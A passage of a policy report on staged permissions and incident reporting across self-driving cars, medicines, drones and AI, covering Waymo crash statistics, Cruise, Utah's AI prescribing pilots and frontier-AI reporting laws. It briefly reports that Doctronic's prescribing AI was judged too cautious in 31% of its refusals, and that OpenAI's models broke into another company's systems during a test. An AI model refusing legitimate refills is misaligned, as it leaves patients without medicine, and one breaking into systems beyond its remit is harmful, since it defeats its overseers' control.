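Hard braking is the clearest improvement, since every company can use its cars' sensors to measure it by the same definition. The measure of system failures is closer to the old disengagement measure, because companies still have to judge which takeovers followed a malfunction. Industry representatives had asked for the new measure, arguing correctly that disengagement reports included too many routine takeovers.

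Another problem is that the definition of immobilisation might be too narrow. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. A large mileage total can hide a fleet-wide failure like this. Many of the stops might not count as immobilisations under the new rule, because the cars eventually completed their trips.

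### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian too and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The suspension order, in a California Public Utilities Commission file, states that Cruise failed to disclose the attempt to pull over. The DMV said it learned of the later movement from another agency and received the additional footage on 13 October, as quoted in VentureBeat's *GM driverless car subsidiary Cruise suspended by California DMV*. On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise responded that it had proactively shared information with regulators soon after the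 crash. It later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report about the crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

The DMV's power to suspend permits worked once the agency had the facts. One crash could not show how often Cruise's cars would injure people, but it revealed a dangerous response that other cars with the same software might repeat. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* that the suspension did not affect testing with a safety driver. Cruise could therefore have kept collecting evidence at lower risk. It never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

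However, the suspension came 22 days after the crash. Until another agency mentioned the dragging, the department was judging the car by an account in which it hit somebody and then stopped, roughly as a careful human driver would have done.

The 2026 rules make it easier for the DMV to tighten a permit in steps, and a regulator is more likely to use a moderate power than one that could close a business. In August 2023 the DMV's only formal options were suspension and revocation, so it had to rely on Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a driver in the car, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

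The rules do less to reduce the DMV's reliance on the company's account. Deployed cars must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the part of the crash that Cruise left out came afterwards. The DMV may ask for more footage if it knows that more exists. Police officers can also write notices when an automated car breaks a traffic law, but after a traffic stop the company must pass the notice to the DMV.

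### Accelerated approval of medicines

The FDA created *accelerated approval* in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials to finish. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumours, which takes months to observe, before anyone knows whether it extends survival, which takes years. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial*. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval into a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

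This design has an entry condition and a promotion rule but no exposure cap, since doctors can prescribe the drug to as many patients as they like from the first day. Early sales also weaken the company's incentive to finish the trial, because it is already earning income that a bad result could end. Patients may be unwilling to join a trial that could give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

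In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date, and for four of those, a trial was more than five years late.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approvals, at least nine of them without that evidence. Some conversions relied on another surrogate measure, such as the time before a tumour grows. Companies had withdrawn ten of the 46, and seven were still unresolved.

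The drugs outside the 43% may still have worked, because some trials were unfinished and others did not measure survival well. Early access can also save lives. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, received accelerated approval in 2001, and later trials confirmed its benefit. But patients and insurers could not know in advance which drugs later trials would support.

Withdrawing permission has sometimes been very slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, because it had reduced births before 37 weeks, a surrogate for the baby's health. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that it neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

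The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 tightened the duty to run confirmatory trials. The FDA can now require a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it must set the trial's conditions, such as a target completion date, by the day of approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Starting the trial before approval is probably the most useful change, because researchers can recruit patients before the drug is on sale. It is too early to compare long-term outcomes under the new law with those under the old rules.

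### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from some state rules while the company tries out an AI service. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the office had pilots with four health companies by October 2026. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

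The company Doctronic began the first pilot in January 2026. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Nolla Health's AI, which the state approved in October, writes new prescriptions for acne. The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

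| What doctors check | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Both pilots reduce supervision after a set number of patients. Doctronic's agreement also names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but does not state a score the company must reach. Reaching the patient count does not show that a stage went well. If Doctronic's first 250 patients produced no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. The same calculation for Nolla gives 12 among 400 patients.

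Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor supported it.

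The 97% figure is too favourable because the second doctors examined only cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so their opinions could raise the score but never lower it. In a fairer check, they would also review a random sample of the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

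Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may help patients who would otherwise run out of medicine, but the results from the first five months would then describe an older version. A good promotion rule would restart at least part of the count after such a change.

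After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic classed the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because doctors checked every request, the lack of reported incidents mostly shows that the AI and the doctors together were safe. The disagreements are better evidence of what the AI might do alone.

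In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That addresses the worry about the first phase but not the later ones. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so Utah has not rushed to reduce supervision. But it may reduce supervision more than planned in the second phase. The agreement calls for doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will have 10% of cases checked. The office's director can approve such a change in writing. Checking only 10% would provide considerably weaker evidence. If the AI made one serious error in every 1,000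 renewals, a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

Utah's office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it has limited means of learning when it should. Doctronic must report harm to patients only if it becomes aware of it, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that never tells the company. Utah also has no comparison between the AI's renewals and ordinary ones, which doctors often approve without speaking to the patient. It could ask the same independent reviewers to examine a few hundred ordinary renewals alongside the AI's, without telling them which are which.

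### Limited releases of AI models

Developers of frontier models have staged releases voluntarily. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news articles, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Outsiders learned a fair amount in those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the second-smallest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was the weakest finding, because anyone could run a downloaded copy in private and nobody knew how much people used the model or what they did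 with it.

The staging also failed to cap exposure. In August 2019 two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Once OpenAI had released the weights itself, it could not return to an earlier stage.

OpenAI kept DALL·E 2, an image generator it introduced in 2022, on its own computers and planned to admit up to 1,000 new users a week. After users had made three million images, the company reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags. That is roughly one confirmed violation per 6,700 downloaded or shared images. OpenAI knew how much the model was being used and could close accounts. But the figure leaves out violations that the filters missed, and it would have been better evidence for expanding access if OpenAI had announced beforehand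 what rate would be low enough.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was meant both to collect evidence and to give defenders time to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. A drug trial cannot make later patients less vulnerable in this way. But the benefit lasts only until a competitor develops a similar model, and OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra seven months after Mythos Preview.

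Much of the public evidence about what Mythos Preview could do to a network came from AISI's tests, which did not depend on the limited release. The release could have produced other data, such as the number of misuse attempts per million queries and how quickly partners repaired the flaws they found. A regulator that wanted that data would have had to ask for it before the first partner got access.

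### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a staged permit for the whole industry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Capability limits could also cover internal deployment.

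Such limits need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage one word or word fragment at a time and records the probability it assigned to each one that actually came next. For N fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N]

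A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower score. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute during training, before anybody uses the model, which makes it attractive for a rule fixed in advance.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep building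 more dangerous models with the same perplexity.

Kaplan's objection is convincing, because perplexity would be a surrogate measure with the same weakness as disengagements, which is that companies could control the score without controlling the risk. Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next word, so by this measure AI passed human ability years ago.

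Companies could instead base the limits on how well a model performs dangerous tasks, such as taking over a simulated network. Those tests are more directly related to the harm, but a developer could keep the model's score down by giving it too little time or poor tools. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, with the authority to insist on access before the model crossed the next limit.

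## Crash reports and adverse-event reports: automated vehicles, medicines and drones

A regulator that widens permission in stages needs to hear about failures soon after they happen, and mandatory incident reporting makes companies report what they know. Reports of one or two crashes can alert the regulator to a defect. Measuring risk from thousands of reports takes much more work and usually requires data that the reporting rule does not collect.

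### The Standing General Order

Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes of cars with automation. It used a Standing General Order, a demand for information under existing law, so it could collect reports without first writing a regulation. By 2026 the Order named 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

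The Order covers *automated driving systems*, such as those in Waymo's taxis, which do all the driving within set conditions. It also covers *Level 2* systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This includes crashes where the system hands back control, or the driver takes over, shortly before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the current triggers and deadlines.

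| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something | No report |

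These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and companies with automated driving systems had to report even the slightest contact. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, and no longer requires monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. The changes reduce paperwork, but they also make crash counts from before and after June 2025 harder to compare, because the new thresholds alone could explain a fall in reported crashes.

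The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, but the company does not have to look for crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose cars transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Ranking carmakers by number of reports would penalise those with the best information.

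### The dispute over renewing the Order

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of reports under the same rules. It also plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation. Most of the 14 comments it had received supported the extension, but many asked for changes.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports renewal but objects to the notice rule. Its main example is Ford, which collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not set them up to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its cars to find their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it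 already covers information from any source. That does not answer the objection, because Ford had received no information about the crashes before the post and the call.

Consumer Reports also wants fewer redactions. Companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. An investigator needs all three to work out why a car crashed. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted federal records of those crashes. NHTSA sees the full reports, so redaction mainly hinders outside researchers.

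To make risk easier to calculate, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by American car insurers, wants companies to report their mileage every month by location. It also wants NHTSA to keep one record per crash and ban the redaction of whole crash accounts. NHTSA refused to add mileage, saying that the Order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that the agency could ask for mileage during an investigation.

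The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the United States, objects to continuing the Order in its current form. It wants to exempt Level 2 systems and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in European rules. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and 440 feet in five. A crash would fall outside the shorter window if the driver had taken over ten seconds earlier from a system that was making errors. NHTSA kept the 30-second window for that reason, and kept Level 2 systems because reports on them had informed numerous investigations.

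The carmakers also complain about cost. NHTSA estimates 19,208 hours of work a year, worth about $2.4 million. The Alliance fairly objects that companies must also examine many crashes that turn out not to be reportable. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about $1.50 for each new car sold in the country.

The Alliance adds that the data lack context because they include no mileage, but that is a better reason to collect mileage than to collect less data. Companies with driverless fleets already log every mile, so reporting monthly totals would add little work. Mileage is harder to collect for privately owned Level 2 cars, because some cannot send the manufacturer data on when the system is on.

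The Order also does not cover harm that involves no collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Blocking a fire engine without causing a collision does not count as a crash under the Order's definition. NHTSA declined to add near misses to the reporting requirement because of the extra work for companies.

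### From reports to a crash rate

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, uses the Order's reports to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The table shows the steps from the raw reports to a rate.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect the reports on highly automated cars | 1,692 reports |
| Merge reports about the same incident | 977 incidents |
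| Remove incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or had a human driving, and two without a usable description | 736 crashes |
| Keep crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 crashes |
| Keep Waymo's cars with no human driver | 64 crashes |
| Divide by about 50 million driverless miles | 1.28 per million miles |
| Calculate the human rate in the same areas and years | 4.06 per million miles |

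Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Many duplicates came from the old reporting rules. General Motors owned Cruise, for example, so both companies reported each Cruise crash.

Matching the reports to police records matters most. Human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, but Waymo had to report one to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. Without this step, they would have counted 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, and Waymo would have seemed 83% more dangerous than human drivers.

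The answer depends on judgement. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, Teoh and colleagues were confident about 25 and classed the other 39 as "maybe". They counted both groups, and including the maybes works against Waymo. With only the 25, the reduction would have been 88%. As a check, they looked at whether Waymo had recorded police involvement. It had for 68% of the crashes they considered reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest, so their judgements were at least roughly right.

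Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that passed the same police test, but the study gives no rate for them. California's 2026 rules require mileage from every permit holder, but no national rule does. The method will also become impractical as fleets grow. The researchers read accounts of fewer than 1,000 incidents from three and a half years, but NHTSA now expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems.

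The combined figure includes cities with very different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that result is based on two Waymo crashes.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's own researchers count only crashes with clear consequences, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, so that they don't have to judge written accounts. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles. According to a summary by Human Progress, it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Separating crashes by type helps show where the improvement comes from. Human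 drivers cause many intersection crashes by running red lights or misjudging a gap, and software can largely avoid both mistakes.

Waymo continues the comparison on its website. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

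Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

The human crash rate also depends on how Waymo treats unreported crashes. The government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to compensate. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious-injury crashes, although some of those may also go unreported.

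Geography can matter even more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues put the rate there at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from where the driving takes place. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs.

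Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 47% below the human rate with the lower benchmark, instead of 90%. The comparison with the lower benchmark is too harsh, since Waymo's count includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues might have excluded. Comparing a city-centre taxi with city-centre drivers is also reasonable. But the two figures differ enough that regulators themselves should choose the benchmark, before seeing the results.

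Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted human drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can crash less often than human drivers do without being safe. A regulator might prefer to require that cars match a sober, attentive driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

### What the data show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate in their data, there would have been about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

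Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if no one died, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him. Neither crash suggests a fault in Waymo's driving, but both belong in the comparison because the human rate also includes every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, whoever was to blame.

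At that human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in only two by June 2026, the 95% upper limit on their expected number over that distance would be 6.3, slightly too high to show that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human-driven cars. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so readers cannot work out the number of deaths from them.

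The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger and makes a lower death rate likely, provided that the crashes Waymo avoids include the kinds that kill people. Waymo has also changed the fleet's software many times over those miles, and the total is not evidence about other companies' cars.

### Insurance claims as a separate check

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports or a company's account of a crash. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, led by Luigi Di Lillo, studied claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found nine claims for property damage and two for injury. These were 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Compared with drivers of the newest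 cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Liability claims mostly measure harm that somebody blames on the car. They leave out many crashes in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo, so they are a better test of whether the software causes harm than of how often its cars crash. The estimate rests on only two injury claims, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be as small as about 70%. Claims can also arrive years after a crash. Waymo helped to write the study.

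Waymo has a substantial advantage under all these methods. Because the methods have different weaknesses, one bad assumption is unlikely to explain the result. But they all depend on mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to publish its mileage.

### Faults in the crash data

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, included companies that publish no mileage by comparing the types of crashes automated cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. This comparison cannot show whether a company's cars are safe, because a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still have far too many.

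The work also exposed three faults that can mislead anyone who uses the federal data.

Companies record driverless operation differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". A researcher who selected only "None" would get 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including "Remote" entries raises the total to 576. But a remote operator may be steering the car or only advising its software, and the data do not distinguish between the two.

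Towing is a poor measure of how serious a crash was. People usually have a car towed because it is too damaged to drive, but a driverless fleet may also have to tow a barely scratched car if its software cannot resume driving. In 791 of the crashes Jang studied, only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing collisions seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing collisions remained.

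Driverless cars have lower injury rates partly because many of them are empty. About 52% of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Jang examined crashes that count as serious under the measure that includes any tow, and found that somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Allowing for empty cars removes about 42% of the apparent gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes.

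Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question. An empty car puts fewer people at risk, but that does not mean its software drives better. Teoh and colleagues add that driverless taxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic.

Jang also tested whether a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could classify the accounts instead of a person reading them. It identified the crash type correctly about 74% of the time. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only seven. Jang attributes this to the wording of the accounts, which the companies write. NHTSA could avoid much of the problem by requiring companies to record the crash type and the kind of damage in standard categories, as IIHS has asked.

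### Reports of side effects

Drug regulators have relied on reports of side effects for decades. In the United States, a company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that is not listed on the drug's label. Doctors and patients can report side effects voluntarily. Regulators call these *spontaneous reports* because they depend on someone suspecting the drug and deciding to report it.

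The reports do not show how many people took the drug, so analysts compare drugs with one another. Suppose 4% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

(share of reports on this drug that mention the problem)/(share of reports on other drugs that mention it) = 4

A common rule marks a problem for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the result passes a statistical test. A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk, because news coverage may have led doctors to report liver failure, or the drug may have so few other side effects that liver failure makes up a large share of its reports.

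Most side effects never reach the database. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared reports with a fuller count of side effects. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Sixty reports would represent about 330 cases at the lower rate and 3,000 at the higher one, so multiplying reports by a standard correction would give a precise number with little evidence to support it.

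Spontaneous reports work best when a side effect is rare and distinctive. A few cases of an unusual liver disease in young patients on the same drug will attract attention. A drug that causes more heart attacks in older people is much harder to detect, because many of them would have had heart attacks anyway and their doctors have no reason to suspect the drug.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx had this kind of side effect. The FDA approved it in May 1999, mainly for arthritis. It was meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers, and in 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients showed that it did. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller.

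The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

A trial with a placebo group settled the question in 2004. It enrolled about 2,600 patients to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September, more than five years after its approval.

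David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues then published a study of the medical records of 1.4 million people in a Californian health plan. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it applies one health plan's results to the whole country.

Enough patients had taken Vioxx to reveal the risk, but regulators lacked a routine way to link prescriptions to later heart attacks and compare the patients with similar people on other drugs. By the usual formula, detecting a difference between 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years takes about 3,400 patient-years in each group, or roughly 41,000 monthly prescriptions. American pharmacies filled more than 100 million prescriptions for Vioxx.

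### Starting from patient records

Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build such a system, partly because of Vioxx. The result, Sentinel, uses the records of health insurers and hospital groups, which hold data on more than 100 million people. These organisations convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, it sends each organisation a program to run and receives only the totals.

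A Sentinel analysis begins with everyone who started taking a drug, whether or not anything went wrong. It counts how long each person took the drug and looks for later diagnoses, such as a heart attack. It does the same for people who started a similar drug. Sentinel therefore has the exposure data and comparison group that spontaneous reports lack, and it does not depend on a doctor suspecting the drug.

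An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. The agency soon received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the usual treatment. But doctors tend to report problems with new drugs more than familiar ones, and they already knew that warfarin causes bleeding. The FDA checked insurance records through Sentinel's pilot version and found that bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran, and it left dabigatran on the market.

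That first analysis made only limited adjustments for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but found that it caused more bleeding in the gut. Patient records cannot replace a randomised trial, because doctors choose who gets which drug. The records also tend to leave out details such as smoking and the use of over-the-counter painkillers.

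Sentinel is also poor at detecting side effects that nobody has suspected, because most analyses begin with a particular drug and diagnosis. Regulators can use spontaneous reports to decide what to look for, then use patient records to estimate how common it is. NHTSA has crash reports, which are the equivalent of spontaneous reports, but it would need mileage from every company to estimate how common crashes are.

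### Drone accidents

The US reporting rule for small commercial drones, section 107.9 of the FAA's regulations, is much simpler. Pilots have ten days to report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Damage is measured by the cost of repair, or by the property's value if it is destroyed.

The FAA can use these reports to investigate individual accidents. Several reports of the same model losing power could reveal a faulty battery, and the reported injuries could help the agency check its tests of how badly a falling drone hurts people. But whether a pilot has to report a failure depends partly on what was underneath the drone. If the battery fails over an empty field, the pilot does not have to report it, even though the next failure might happen over a crowd.

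The rule is even less suited to measuring the risk to other aircraft. A drone that passes 50 feet from a helicopter without causing injury or damage doesn't have to be reported. Recreational flights generally fall outside the rule, and a pilot may not know about a collision. In September 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and damaged a rotor blade. The drone's owner was flying it for fun and had lost sight of it. He learned of the collision only when federal investigators traced him from a piece of the wreckage.

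This rule also does not require drone pilots to report how much they fly, so the FAA cannot calculate an accident rate. The BEYOND programme did record flights as well as accidents, but observers watched for other aircraft on most of its long-distance flights. Since 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position. Regulators could use receivers around a city to pick up those signals and estimate how many drones fly there, and for how long, without asking pilots to keep another log. The receivers would miss drones whose owners ignore the broadcast rule, which may be the ones most likely to cause an accident.

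## Incident reports and disclosure for frontier AI models

An AI model can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone, and its developer may hold the only records that explain why it did so. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and a state official concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

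### What the laws collect

| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Other evidence for the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Registration of large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Set by the Act | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
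| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Documents and access to models, on demand |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the dates for New York and Illinois, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audits.

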